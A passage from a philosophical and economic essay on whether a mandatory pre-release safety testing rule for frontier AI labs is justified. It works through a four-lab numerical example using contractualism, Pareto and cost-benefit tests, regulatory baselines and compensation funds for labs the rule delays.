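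Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument has limits. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would want the gamble if she knew he would win it and the sure thing if she knew he would lose. Her choice under full information would depend on the outcome, so the argument would not apply. The same is true if everyone would win or lose together. A fair chance might also have value in itself. If losing is less unfair to a child who could have won, Teresa has to weigh that against the worse result, and may reasonably choose the gamble. An agent for Adam and Bill may also have good reason to do what both of them want. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials are never merely such agents, because they must also ensure that benefits and burdens are shared fairly.

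### Full information and the four labs

If the legislature knew that the rule would avert an accident, it would adopt the rule for every lab's sake, since even the delayed lab would end up 86 ahead. If it knew that the rule would make no difference to accidents, every lab would be worse off under the rule, so it would reject the rule, at least if only the labs' interests counted. A fully informed legislature's choice would therefore depend on which case held, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument gives no reason to reject the testing rule. An accident would hurt all four labs, so their position is much like that of a single patient.

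The argument does matter for who has to wait. Suppose the legislature could make all four labs wait briefly, losing 3.5 each, instead of delaying one lab chosen at random, which would lose 12. The shared wait raises the total loss from 12 to 14 and lowers each lab's expected gain from 3 to 2.5, so all four labs would vote for the random delay.

| | Expected gain per lab | Cost of the rule to each lab, once the results are in |
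|---|---|---|
| One lab waits | 3 | 14 for one lab, 2 for the other three |
| All four wait briefly | 2.5 | 5.5 for every lab |

The costs in the last column are the same whether or not an accident was coming. A legislature with enough concern for the worst-off lab would therefore prefer the shared wait in every case. By Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's reasoning, that legislature should choose the shared wait now, even though all the labs want otherwise.

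The legislature has to weigh probabilities when it decides on the rule itself, but it can still give extra weight to the firm that loses. The delayed lab has an expected loss of 6, and each of the other three has an expected gain of 6. The rule is therefore worth adopting even if a unit lost by the delayed lab counts for more than a unit gained by another, as long as it counts for less than three times as much.

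### The hostage behind the thin glass

Rüger objects that Frick's view lets ignorance change what we owe people. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box is ordinary glass and the others are heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta, who would die, or at the other 25, whom the cracking glass would disfigure. Each of the 25 would drop to 9.5 on a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health). A contractualist spares Zeta, because no single disfigurement is nearly as bad as a death.

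Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then requires you to let the person in the weak box die, even though nobody's injury has changed in size. Rüger thinks this brings back the adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid, because whether the person dies now depends on how many others would be disfigured.

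Rüger also imagines a vaccine that is certain to fail 1,000 children with a particular genotype. Frick's view forbids using the vaccine if we know who they are, but permits it if a computer failure has wiped out the test results. Frick discusses a similar case, in which identifying the children would be possible but very expensive, and accepts the vaccine because there are limits to what anyone must spend on finding out.

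Those limits matter for legislation. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that a decider who can easily learn who will lose should do so, and can't appeal to ignorance afterwards. If trying the draft tests on existing models would easily show which lab is likely to be delayed, a legislature that skipped the trial would have a poor excuse, even if it could truthfully say that each lab had a one-in-four chance of delay as far as it knew.

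An older worry about the ex ante view is that it seems to allow a rule that forces a few people, chosen at random, to undergo dangerous medical experiments, since such a rule could improve everyone's prospects. Few would think this acceptable. As Suikkanen explains, Frick answers with a decomposition test, which breaks a policy into stages and requires each voluntary act to be justifiable to each person at the time. The experiments fail the test when someone has to strap down an unwilling subject, because that act can't be justified to the subject.

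The testing rule also has such a stage, when the regulator tells a particular lab to wait. Suppose the wait itself, as opposed to the testing, lowers the accident risk by x percentage points. Each lab gains x from the wait, but the waiting lab also loses 12, so its net loss is 12 − x. Each of the other labs would lose x if the regulator let it release. If only the labs' objections count, the wait is justifiable when x is greater than 12 − x, which means that the wait must provide more than 6 of the 8 points by which the whole rule lowers the risk. A delay that gives the lab time to repair a dangerous model might meet that standard, but one caused by a backlog at the testing agency would not.

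Frick's view makes it hard to add the safety of the public to the justification. If the wait lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of 100 million people, it saves 100 lives on average. But each person can object only to a one-in-a-million risk from an early release, and on Frick's view these objections can't be added together. The named lab's certain loss could then outweigh every one of them. Frick accepts that the view goes too far in such cases. Rüger describes a choice between rescuing one trapped miner and cutting the risk of death for 1,000 others from 3% to 1%, which would save 20 of them on average. Frick would let other moral principles, concerned with the total loss of life, override his view here. Rüger calls this ad hoc, and a safety regulator would constantly have to rely on such exceptions.

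### Whether the ex post view forbids too much

Ex post contractualists count a foreseeable victim's loss in full. This is a problem for them because almost every useful activity has such victims. If planes fly often enough, debris from a plane will eventually injure somebody on the ground. That person's objection to air travel is stronger than any passenger's objection to giving it up, so on the ex post view air travel seems wrong. In Frick's example, the ex post view implies that a million children should each be left with a paralysed leg because some of them would otherwise die.

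Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, counts a harm in full only if it is close to certain that at least one person will suffer it. For smaller risks, even an ex post contractualist might discount the harm. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, doubts that the difference between guaranteed and merely likely harm can matter so much. If a coin toss will hurt either A or B, a tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and hurts nobody shouldn't change whether the toss is permissible. Endörfer's test avoids this problem because it requires only near-certainty, but it still needs a probability cutoff.

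In the four-lab example, the rule is sure to delay one lab, while an accident has only a 10% chance without the rule. If we count the delay in full and discount the accident, the delayed lab has an objection of 6 to the rule, and each of the other labs has an objection of 6 to going without it. On Scanlon's theory the number of labs on each side can break a tie, so the rule narrowly survives, by three to one. If the loss from a delay were more than 12, the delayed lab would have the strongest objection and could veto the rule. But every lab would expect to gain from the rule as long as that loss was less than 24. The two kinds of contractualism therefore disagree about the rule when the loss is between 12 and 24.

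That result depends on judging the rule over one generation of models. Over 30 generations without the rule, the chance of at least one accident is about 96%, so an accident is foreseeable too and the loss of 100 counts in full. Delays also add up, but under the rule a lab with average luck would lose 90 to delays and 60 to testing, and avoid 240 in accident losses. The ex post objection to a long-lasting rule is therefore much weaker, at least when the delays don't keep falling on the same lab.

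Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by allowing people to object afterwards to the risks they lived under as well as to the harms they suffered. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith still has a complaint. Similarly, a lab without the testing rule would have lived with a 10% risk of a ruinous accident, even if no accident would have happened. The regulator could truthfully tell the delayed lab that the rule had removed most of that risk. The proposal shows that an ex post contractualist can accept useful risks, but it is little help in deciding which ones, because Suikkanen doesn't say how much such risks should count against actual losses, and different weights give different verdicts.

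### Fifty cents for an arm

Endörfer's main argument is about what we owe the victim once the harm has happened. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. Suppose also that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. Ex post compensation goes only to those who actually lose, so Jeb would get $500,000. Ex ante compensation goes to everyone exposed to a risk, so each of the ten million would get 50 cents. Either scheme would cost about $5 million.

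Beforehand, the two schemes are worth the same to anyone neutral about risk. If the payment to everyone rose to a dollar, such a person would prefer that scheme. An ex ante contractualist therefore can't explain why Jeb should get more than his 50 cents after losing an arm. Endörfer finds this callous, and thinks we would owe Jeb the $500,000 even if he had chosen the smaller payment himself.

One reply is that we must help Jeb anyway, because everyone has a duty to aid people in serious trouble when doing so requires little sacrifice. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only a trip to the hospital, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be. If it requires us to replace the $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too. Jeb would then have no strong objection to air travel, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage, that it forbids less than the ex post view.

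Another reply is that most people dislike risk, and would rather have cover against a disaster than 50 cents in hand. Endörfer accepts this but says that a larger payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, but contractualists can't count the total as an objection, and each payer's share may be modest. Endörfer concludes that risk aversion can't reliably explain why victims should get their money afterwards.

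In the case of the labs, a government could pay each lab 3 before the delay or pay the delayed lab in full afterwards, and either scheme would cost it 12. If no accident was coming, the delayed lab would end up 11 behind under the first scheme and 2 behind under the second. Risk-neutral labs would be indifferent between the schemes beforehand, and would prefer the first if it paid them an extra 0.1 each.

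It is much less clear that this would be callous. Jeb gains nothing from air travel, had no way to avoid the debris and has lost an arm. The labs all benefit from fewer accidents, and they routinely take commercial risks. A lab that accepted 3 for bearing the risk of delay and then demanded 12 would look like a company that had declined insurance and then tried to claim on it. Endörfer's argument is stronger for a firm that never stood to gain from the rule.

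Compensation also makes the ex post view more permissive. A victim who receives enough money no longer has the strongest objection, so the risky activity can go ahead. This works better for firms than for people, since money can make up for a lost sale but not for a lost life. But Endörfer notes that it would be wrong to point a mostly loaded revolver at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, even with full payment for any injury. Discriminatory or stigmatising treatment is wrong for reasons that compensation doesn't remove, and a rule written to slow down one disliked company might be wrong in the same way.

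### A hidden flaw and a piece of bad luck

Two labs in very different positions may appear to have the same chance of delay. Suppose one lab's model already has a dangerous flaw from training when the legislature votes, and the test is certain to find it. Another lab's model is sound, but the test tries a random sample of attacks, and an unlucky sample would set off a false alarm. Nobody knows about the flaw at the time of the vote, and each lab appears to have a one-in-four chance of delay.

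According to Rüger, Frick thinks it makes no moral difference whether such an outcome is already settled or still open, as long as nobody knows it. Rüger agrees. Steuwer disagrees, and explains why with two cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In both cases, a government can stop a plague in the Midwest either in a way that makes Bob Johnson of Florida lose a leg or in a way that kills exactly one of 40 million Californians. In the first case, a dust cloud would kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. That person would be certain to die if the government chose this option, so Steuwer gives their objection full weight and concludes that Bob must lose his leg. In the second case, a giant roulette wheel would pick the victim. Until it spins, nobody faces more than a one-in-40-million risk of death, so Steuwer would spare Bob.

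By this reasoning, the lab with the flaw has the stronger grievance. It was always going to fail the test, so its expected result under the rule was a loss of 6, not a gain of 3.

One account of fair lotteries reaches a similar conclusion. It holds that whoever chooses the lottery should be able to tell the loser truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way, and that the loser, as the person they now are, could then have won. A coin toss passes this test, because a slight change in the throw would have reversed the result. But suppose we used the forgotten numbers from a lottery that assigned the same two people to universities 25 years ago. The odds would still be even as far as anyone knows, but with a different number the loser would have gone to another city, made other friends and become a rather different person. It is hardly true that the loser, as they are now,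 could easily have won. The requirement is meant to respect losers as they are and to avoid giving them hopes that were empty from the start. It also applies to social risks, so we can offer a worse justification to a child whose genes guaranteed that a vaccine would fail than to a child who was simply unlucky.

The lab with the false alarm can truthfully be told that another sample of attacks would have cleared its model, but the lab with the flaw can't, because its model would have failed on any sample. If the flaw came from one bad batch of data, the company would have been much the same without it, but the test still gave the company no chance of passing. If the flaw came from the training method on which the founders built the company, a version that passed would hardly be the same company.

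Yet the flawed lab may not need this kind of reason. Lotteries are for people with equally good claims to something they can't share, and a dangerous model has a weaker claim to release than a safe one. The regulator can tell the flawed lab that its model was dangerous and that the delay gave it time to repair the model, which is a good reason even if the lab never had a chance of passing. It can tell the lab with the false alarm only that it was unlucky, which is true but a weak answer to a company that wasn't allowed to sell a sound model. So the unlucky lab has the better complaint about the delay, though the flawed lab has the better complaint about what it was told if the legislature said it had a good chance.

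The lab with the flawed model is also more responsible for its situation than the child in the vaccine case. The lab chose its data and methods and could have looked for the flaw, whereas nobody chooses their genes. But sometimes a lab couldn't have found the flaw, for instance if it came with a component that any careful buyer would have trusted, and then the lab is more like the child. The danger is still a sufficient reason to hold back its model, but a much weaker reason to make that lab bear the whole cost of the delay.

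## Must a safety rule benefit every firm at all?

A lab that loses from the testing rule can ask what justifies its loss, but a legislature may not need to show that any lab gains. People who neither own nor run an AI company also bear the risk of an accident, and a law can protect them even if it costs every company money.

### Harm to people outside the labs

In the original four-lab example, an accident costs each lab 100, so the labs profit from safety. Suppose instead that an accident costs each lab only 10 but costs people outside the labs 1,000 in total. The testing rule still cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%. That reduction is now worth only 0.8 to each lab, while testing and the risk of a delay still cost each lab 5 on average. Each lab therefore expects to lose 4.2, or 16.8 across all four, while people outside the labs expect to gain 80. A legislature that rejected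 the rule because no lab gained would make outsiders bear an extra expected loss of 80 to save the labs 16.8.

Such a rule is justified because the labs have no right to expose others to a danger that they could reduce at moderate cost. Laws against drink-driving and dumping industrial waste are justified in the same way, and their defenders don't claim that drivers and factories profit from them. The harm still has to be large enough. If an accident cost outsiders 210 instead of 1,000, their expected gain from the rule would only equal the labs' loss, and the legislature would need another reason to adopt it.

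If a government defends a rule mainly as a service to the firms, a lab that doubts the danger could say that it would rather save the 5 and accept the risk, as a homeowner may go without fire insurance. But the lab can't waive a protection that exists for other people.

Firms may also agree on a rule at the public's expense. Suppose an accident again costs each lab 100 and still costs outsiders 1,000. A lighter testing rule would cut the risk only to 5%, but would cost each lab just 0.5 and delay nobody. Each lab would gain 4.5 from it, compared with 3 from the full rule, so all four would vote for the lighter one. If only the labs count, replacing the full rule with the lighter one is a Pareto improvement. The change makes the labs 6 better off in total but raises the public's expected loss by 30.

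*Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency* introduces Pareto efficiency with the example of a contract that satisfies both parties and affects nobody else. A deal among AI labs about how much danger to allow would also affect people outside the deal. The same problem can arise when legislators negotiate a bill with the companies it will bind, as happened before New York weakened its AI law. We can't tell from the companies' support for the final version whether the public gained or lost from the changes.

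Adding the public to the Pareto test creates a new difficulty, because some members of the public also lose. If a rule delays a medical model, it fails a strict Pareto test if even one patient is worse off because of the delay.

### Who is entitled to the baseline?

Comparing the labs' position with and without the rule shows what they lose, but not that they had a right to it.

*Compensating Regulatory Losers*, by the law professor Todd Aagaard (2025), argues that most writing on whether to compensate the losers from regulation makes this mistake. Such writing counts the burden of complying with a rule but ignores the injuries that the law fails to prevent. This makes firms' past windfalls from weak regulation look like permanent entitlements, and it leaves out the people whom the law did not protect.

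Aagaard measures outsiders' losses against a baseline of completely effective regulation and calls them "unregulatory" burdens. In the example where the accident costs each lab 10, the testing rule reduces outsiders' expected loss from 100 to 20. The 20 remains because the rule leaves a 2% risk. That is more than the 16.8 that the rule costs the labs, so listing only the labs as losers would omit the larger loss.

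Felix Mormann's Jotwell review of the article quotes its claim that "[t]oday's regulatory burdens are yesterday's unregulatory benefits." Mormann asks why a toy maker should receive compensation for a ban on toxic materials if the children who played with the toxic toys receive none. Similarly, a lab that released three generations of models before the testing rule avoided about 15 in testing and delay costs. Over the same period, all four labs together exposed outsiders to an extra expected loss of 240 because they were not subject to the rule. This reply is weaker against a new lab, which has to obey the rule but never benefited from its absence.

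Aagaard concludes that fairness rarely requires compensation for the burdens of regulation. Corrective justice aims to restore a fair balance that a wrong has upset, but no such balance existed if the law had let the firm harm others. Distributive justice, as Aagaard understands it, requires relief mainly when a rule would deepen entrenched inequality, and few frontier labs could claim that a safety rule does this. Aagaard thinks politicians who help the losing firms anyway should also help people who suffer from a lack of regulation.

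Complete safety is a questionable baseline too. No testing rule can bring the risk to zero, and if complete safety were the baseline, every pedestrian would have a grievance against every careful driver. Many outsiders also use AI products, so they get something in return for the risk. Aagaard's argument is better at showing that the firms' baseline isn't neutral than at establishing a better one.

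Some writers defend the opposite baseline. Bayonne and Davenport (2025), in *The Institutional Effects of Regulatory Takings*, conclude that most regulation, even if legitimate, takes property from the people it burdens, and that those people must be paid the property's full value. The New Zealand Initiative's *Making sense of the case for compensation in regulatory bill* observes that the people who pay for a rule are often not the ones it helps, so a government can make one group worse off for the sake of another. That is a fair warning about regulation, but it applies equally to the lack of regulation, since without the testing rule the labs save money while other people bear the danger.

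The best reply on the firms' behalf is that they relied on the existing law. A lab may have built a data centre and signed contracts expecting that law to stay in place. It broke no rule, and society benefits when companies can plan for the long term. Aagaard finds this argument circular, because relying on a law is reasonable only if no one could foresee its repeal, and in a democracy anyone can foresee that laws may change.

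This answer seems too quick, because a company can know that the law will change someday without knowing when or how. Its complaint is stronger the less it could have known. A lab that started training a model in late 2026, after three states had passed AI safety laws, could hardly claim that a testing rule surprised it. Anthropic had a much better complaint about the June export order, which applied to a model already on sale.

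The public relies on the law too. Vester reports in *Turning Square Corners* that, since the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Regents*, American courts have looked harder at agencies' policy changes that upset the expectations of people who benefited from the old policy. *Regents* concerned immigrants who had come to the United States as children. If reliance counts in favour of a lab that invested under a weak rule, it must also count in favour of people who arranged their lives around a strong one. In either case, it supports fair warning and a careful explanation more than a right to keep the old law.

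### Adding up gains and losses

Governments usually apply a less strict test than Pareto's, asking whether a rule's total benefits exceed its total costs. Since 1981, US presidents have ordered federal agencies to do this for their most important regulations (Cecot 2023, *Efficiency and Equity in Regulation*). The orders don't bind Congress or state legislatures, but legislators often reason the same way. One rationale for this approach is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers.

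*Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare* (Hemel 2025) explains how analysts apply the test. They estimate the most that each person who gains from a policy could pay once it is in force without ending up worse off than before. They enter a negative amount for each person who loses. The policy passes if the sum is positive. When an accident costs each lab 10, the testing rule passes easily, because outsiders gain 80 and the labs lose 16.8.

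The economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that the test can give contradictory results. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a simple case from the philosopher Jules Coleman. In this version, two farmers would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

| | Before the project | After the project |
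|---|---|---|
| Wheat farmer | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Cotton farmer | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

After the project, the cotton farmer could give the wheat farmer a unit of cotton. The wheat farmer would then have one unit of each, which is better than the original two units of wheat, and the cotton farmer would be no worse off. So the project passes. But if they cancelled the project, the wheat farmer could give the cotton farmer a unit of wheat. The cotton farmer would then have one unit of each, which is better than two units of cotton, and the wheat farmer would have one unit of wheat, the same as with the project. So cancelling the project passes as well.

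The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and reversing it doesn't. Just and colleagues think the paradox rarely matters in practice. It disappears if the winners actually pay the losers. It also can't occur if everyone would demand at least as much to give up the change as they would pay to get it, as is usually the case. The testing rule avoids the paradox because reversing it would save the labs only 16.8, too little to compensate outsiders for a loss of at least 80.

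But the gap between what people would pay for a protection and what they would demand to give it up can also make the test favour whichever arrangement came first, which is the bias that Aagaard complains about. Let one unit be $1 million, and suppose that a million poor people live with the risk of an accident. Each would pay $10 for the protection of the testing rule, but would demand $30 to give it up. If the rule doesn't yet exist, it fails the test, because the total of $10 million is less than the labs' loss of $16.8 million. If it already exists, repealing it also fails, because the labs' saving wouldn't cover the $30 million that people would demand.

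The rule fails partly because the people are poor. If they were richer and were willing to pay $40 each, it would pass, even though the danger and the cost to the labs would be the same. Glick and Lozada (2021) argue in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement favours wealthy people and firms, partly because it depends on who already owns what.

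Weighting can reduce this bias. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, proposes giving more weight to a dollar gained or lost by someone with a lower income. In Acland's example, a dollar counts for about 2.5 at the 25th percentile of household income and about 0.5 at the 75th. If the people at risk are at the 25th percentile and the labs' costs fall on shareholders at the 75th, the testing rule's benefit rises from $10 million to a weighted 25 million and its cost falls from $16.8 million to 8.4 million, so the rule passes. Acland limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5 so that the very poorest people's gains don't outweigh everything else, but admits that these limits are arbitrary.

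The White House encouraged agencies to use such weights in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Hemel had criticised the 2023 guidance for counting the benefits of redistribution but not how it reduces people's incentive to earn more. Hemel would count both effects or neither. Counting neither makes sense if Congress already handles redistribution well through taxes, or would adjust taxes to cancel out whatever a regulation redistributes. Cecot is less willing to leave distribution to the tax system and thinks the usual arguments for doing so are outdated or wrong.

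Cecot still defends cost–benefit analysis, because disadvantaged groups tend to do even worse when decisions rest on politics alone. The examples come from environmental regulation, but the point seems at least as strong for AI, where a few rich companies face a large and scattered public. Legislators can cite an official estimate that outsiders would gain 80 when the labs lobby against a rule.

Coplan (2018) argues in *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis* that analysts should also ask whether pollution victims could get compensation. If they couldn't, Coplan thinks this can justify a rule that the usual analysis might reject. The same argument would favour strict rules to prevent AI accidents whose damage would be too large for any lab to pay for.

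### Calabresi's case against Pareto

In *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), Guido Calabresi argues that the Pareto test can't guide policy. He reasons that people would already have made any change that hurt nobody. Anyone who blocks a change must expect to lose something, even if it is only a bargaining advantage or the satisfaction of a moral principle. He infers that no Pareto improvements remain, so every available change has someone who expects to lose.

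The four labs look like a counterexample, because in the original example each would gain if they all tested, yet they don't. Calabresi would reply that their inability to enforce a promise is a real constraint. A law that binds them is like the invention of a better engine, because it makes possible something that wasn't possible before. Calabresi accepts that such inventions sometimes leave everyone better off, but denies that we can criticise present arrangements as if the improvement had always been available.

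This dispute is partly about words. A legislature can ask whether each lab would gain from a testing law, whatever we call the law. But Calabresi is right that it is hard to claim that everyone gains when someone actually objects. If a lab opposes the law because it expects to lose, a legislature that overrides it must judge either that the lab is mistaken or that its loss is acceptable.

Calabresi also attacks attempts to make the Kaldor–Hicks test look neutral between winners and losers. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had suggested treating people as having agreed in advance to any change that passes the test. Calabresi replies that nobody made such an agreement, and that people bargaining over one might have insisted on special protection for the worst off. He adds that ignoring the losses of people who agreed and later regretted it is bad, but ignoring the losses of people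 who never agreed, on the grounds that they should have, is worse. A lab could give the same reply if told that it would have accepted the rule before it knew its position.

Posner also argued that when we know nothing about the winners and losers, we should treat them as alike. Calabresi accepts this when chance decides who loses. The argument therefore applies to the original example, in which the delay falls at random on one of four similar labs, but not to a choice between the labs and the public, because we know a good deal about both. For that choice, Calabresi would have the legislature say openly whose losses it considers more important, and why.

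### Who bears a firm's loss?

When a lab loses 12 from a delay, people eventually bear the loss. Masur and Nash note in the *New York University Law Review* that a change in the law can hurt producers, consumers, employees and investors, depending on what relief the government offers.

In the original example, once everyone knows which lab the rule will delay, that lab expects to lose 6 and the others expect to gain 6 each. An investor who owns 1% of each lab expects to gain 0.12. If the labs are equally valuable, a founder who owns 4% of the delayed lab and nothing else has a holding worth the same as the investor's, but expects to lose 0.24. If 8 of the 12 units lost through the delay are sales that move to the other labs, the investor's expected gain rises to 0.20, while the founder still expects to lose 0.24.

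A diversified investor can gain from a rule even if every lab loses. When an accident costs each lab only 10, an investor who owns 1% of each lab expects to lose 0.168 from the rule. But suppose the investor also owns 1% of other companies that would bear half of the outside losses of 1,000. The lower risk is then worth 0.4 to the investor through those companies. A pension fund with shares in most large companies could therefore support a rule that every lab opposes. Its support would be weaker evidence for the rule if the rule also reduced competition, since an investor in all four labs may profit when they compete less. Some competitors also have stakes in one another. Google, which has its own frontier lab, has invested in Anthropic.

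The founder can't easily spread the risk, but chose to take it and has some control over how safe the lab's models are. An employee usually has less control and can't divide one job among several labs. *Compensating Victims*, a 1980 Cato Institute article, observes that changes in government policy mostly hurt workers through lost jobs or wages. If the delayed lab cuts staff, the gains at the other labs don't help a dismissed worker unless one of them hires that worker. A well-known researcher may find a new job within days, but someone in customer support may take longer. Staff paid partly in shares can lose both their jobs and their savings.

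Customers' losses depend on how easily they can switch. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can try another one, but a hospital that has planned a new service around the delayed model may have to wait. The rule will also protect some of these customers from an accident.

### Can a company have a moral complaint?

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can have intentions of its own, because its internal rules turn the acts of many people into a corporate decision. He concluded that corporations are full members of the moral community. If he is right, the delayed lab may have a complaint of its own, beyond those of its owners and staff.

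Others hold that only individuals have moral claims and that "the lab lost 14" is shorthand for losses to people. Christian List and Philip Pettit take a middle position in *Group Agency* (2011). They think a company can be a real agent and can deserve blame, but that it should have rights only so far as those rights serve individuals.

Suppose the delayed lab's investors all gain from the rule through their other shares, its staff move to equally good jobs and its customers lose nothing by switching. The company itself still loses 14. It's hard to see who could reasonably demand a justification for that loss, which suggests that a company's claim to its profits depends on the people behind it. French's argument doesn't refute this, because a company could act and take blame without having a welfare of its own.

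Governments still aren't free to treat companies however they like, because everyone who works for or invests in companies has an interest in laws that don't single out a disliked firm. But if we follow the contractualists and look for the strongest individual objection, we have to compare the dismissed worker or the ruined founder with the person whom an accident would injure. The lab's total loss doesn't show how much each person loses, since it may be large even if no individual loses much, or small and still include one person's livelihood.

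### What the expected gain is still good for

Even if preventing harm to others can justify a rule that every firm loses from, the firms' expected gains still affect whether the rule is passed and obeyed. A lab that expects to gain 3 has a reason to support the rule, while one that expects to lose 4.2 has a reason to spend up to that amount to defeat it. The public gains 80, but if that is spread over 100 million people, few of them will write to their representatives. A regulator also depends on the labs for much of its information, and firms that support the rule are more likely to report problems that an inspector would miss.

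A legislature accused of favouring a firm's rivals can also cite expected payoffs in its defence. If every lab had the same prospects under the rule, the legislature can say that it didn't choose the loser. This is a good answer because the labs were treated equally, so it would be just as good if every lab had expected to lose 4.2. A rule that gave one lab an expected gain of 1 and the others 10 each would benefit them all in expectation but could still be unfair.

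The firms' interests should count most when nobody else's are at stake. Suppose the delay in the original example comes entirely from a shortage of government testers, and each lab could remove it by paying 1 to hire more. The risk of an accident would stay at 2%, each lab's expected gain would rise from 3 to 5, and customers would get the model sooner, so the legislature should choose the version the labs prefer. The labs also preferred the lighter testing rule to the full one, but that preference couldn't settle the matter because outsiders would have borne an extra expected loss of 30.

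## Should firms that lose be compensated?

In the four-lab example, a levy could repay the lab that the testing rule delays. Each lab, including the delayed one, pays 3 into a fund, and the delayed lab receives the 12 that its wait cost. Every lab then spends 2 on testing and 3 on the levy, so each still expects to gain 3 from the rule.

| What happens | Delayed lab, no levy | Other labs, no levy | Every lab, with levy |
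|---|---|---|---|
| Rule averts an accident (8%) | +86 | +98 | +95 |
| Rule makes no difference to accidents (92%) | −14 | −2 | −5 |
| Average | −6 | +6 | +3 |

The levy puts all four labs in the same position, but in 92% of cases each lab is still 5 worse off than without the rule, so the rule is not an ex post Pareto improvement. In those cases, compensation can only redistribute the loss. If taxpayers added 20 to the fund to cover the labs' losses, the taxpayers would be 20 worse off.

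Justice may still require paying the loser, and so may the law. Economists have mostly asked whether payment has good effects.

### A new law as a business risk

Legal scholars once objected mainly to laws that changed the legal status of past acts. In 1977 the tax scholar Michael Graetz argued that a law can upset past decisions even if it applies only to the future. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) gives the example of an investment that pays off evenly over thirty years. A tax introduced after the first year applies only to later returns, but those are 29 of the 30 years' returns. Almost every reform therefore raises the question of whether to offer transition relief, which is any measure that softens a new law's effect on past investments, such as payment, delay or exemption.

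Kaplow (1986) made the best-known case against relief in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, arguing that uncertainty about the law is much like other uncertainty, which governments normally leave to the market. A lab, for example, gets no public money when a rival releases a better model. If the government promised to cover all flood damage, people would build too much on flood plains, because they would keep the profits without bearing the losses. Similarly, a company that expects compensation if its product is banned as dangerous will make too much of it beforehand.

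By the same reasoning, Kaplow concludes that if a product was always harmful and regulators have only just found out, the best law may penalise past sales too, because otherwise its makers would not have had reason to consider all the harm. This argument doesn't apply if the product became harmful only when circumstances changed. On this view, a lab whose old models could always have helped attackers might owe money for past years rather than receive compensation.

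Kaplow also insists on treating gains and losses alike. If a government pays firms that a law hurts, it should also tax firms that a law helps, which few companies asking for compensation would welcome. The levy partly works as such a tax. If 8 of the 12 units that the delayed lab loses are sales that move to the other three labs, each of those labs gains about 2.7 and pays 3 into the fund.

Before the outcome is known, a risk-neutral lab gains nothing from the levy, because its expected payoff is 3 with or without it. Kaplow thinks large companies with many shareholders are close to risk-neutral, since their investors own other assets. The levy is worth more to a lab owned mostly by its founder.

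### Carelessness

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose labs that expect the fund to pay become careless, and two fail the official test instead of one. The fund now owes 24, so the levy rises to 6 and each lab's expected gain is 8 − 2 − 6, or zero. If careless work also let a few additional dangerous models pass the test, every lab would be worse off than with no rule.

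Labs may deliberately skip thorough checks, even if they foresee that levies will rise as a result. Suppose these checks account for 1 of the 2 units that each lab spends on testing, and cut its chance of delay from 50% to 25%. Without compensation, the checks save the lab an expected 3, so it carries them out. With full compensation, they save it only 0.75, its quarter share of the reduction in levies, so it skips them. If all four labs skip the checks, each saves 1 but pays an extra 3 in levies, and its expected gain falls from 3 to 1. The fund therefore creates a new prisoner's dilemma, much like the one the rule was supposed to solve.

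The usual remedy is to cover only part of the loss. If the fund pays 10 instead of 12, the levy is 2.5 and a delay costs the lab 4.5. The checks then save the lab about 1.1, slightly more than they cost, so it does them. If the rule averts no accident, the delayed lab ends up 6.5 behind and the others 4.5. A small uncovered share is enough when the checks cost little, but more expensive checks would require a larger one.

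An insurer that can see how careful its customers are could charge the risky ones more, which would give them a reason to be careful. In the earlier case, where one lab has a 70% chance of delay and the other three have 10% each, premiums that match the risks would be 8.4 for the exposed lab and 1.2 for each of the others. After paying its premium, the exposed lab would still lose 2.4 from the rule. A flat levy of 3 would give all four labs an expected gain of 3, so the rule would again be an ex ante Pareto improvement, but the exposed lab would have much less reason to reduce its risk.

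Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, suggest promising firms a fixed sum, such as $10 million if Congress enacts a carbon tax. A firm gets the same amount however well it adapts, so it still has a full incentive to limit its losses. A fixed payment of 12 for each failed safety test would similarly encourage labs to repair their models quickly, but it would not encourage them to pass. Although a single firm can rarely cause Congress to pass a tax, any lab can trigger the payment by failing a test, and it would profit from failing if the delay cost it only 4.

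### Is a failed test avoidable?

Compensation makes a firm careless only about losses it could have reduced. Paying for a delay caused by a real flaw would reward the firms that searched least carefully for flaws. Compensating firms for false alarms, or for waits caused by a shortage of testers, would avoid this problem because more careful work on the model could not have prevented either.

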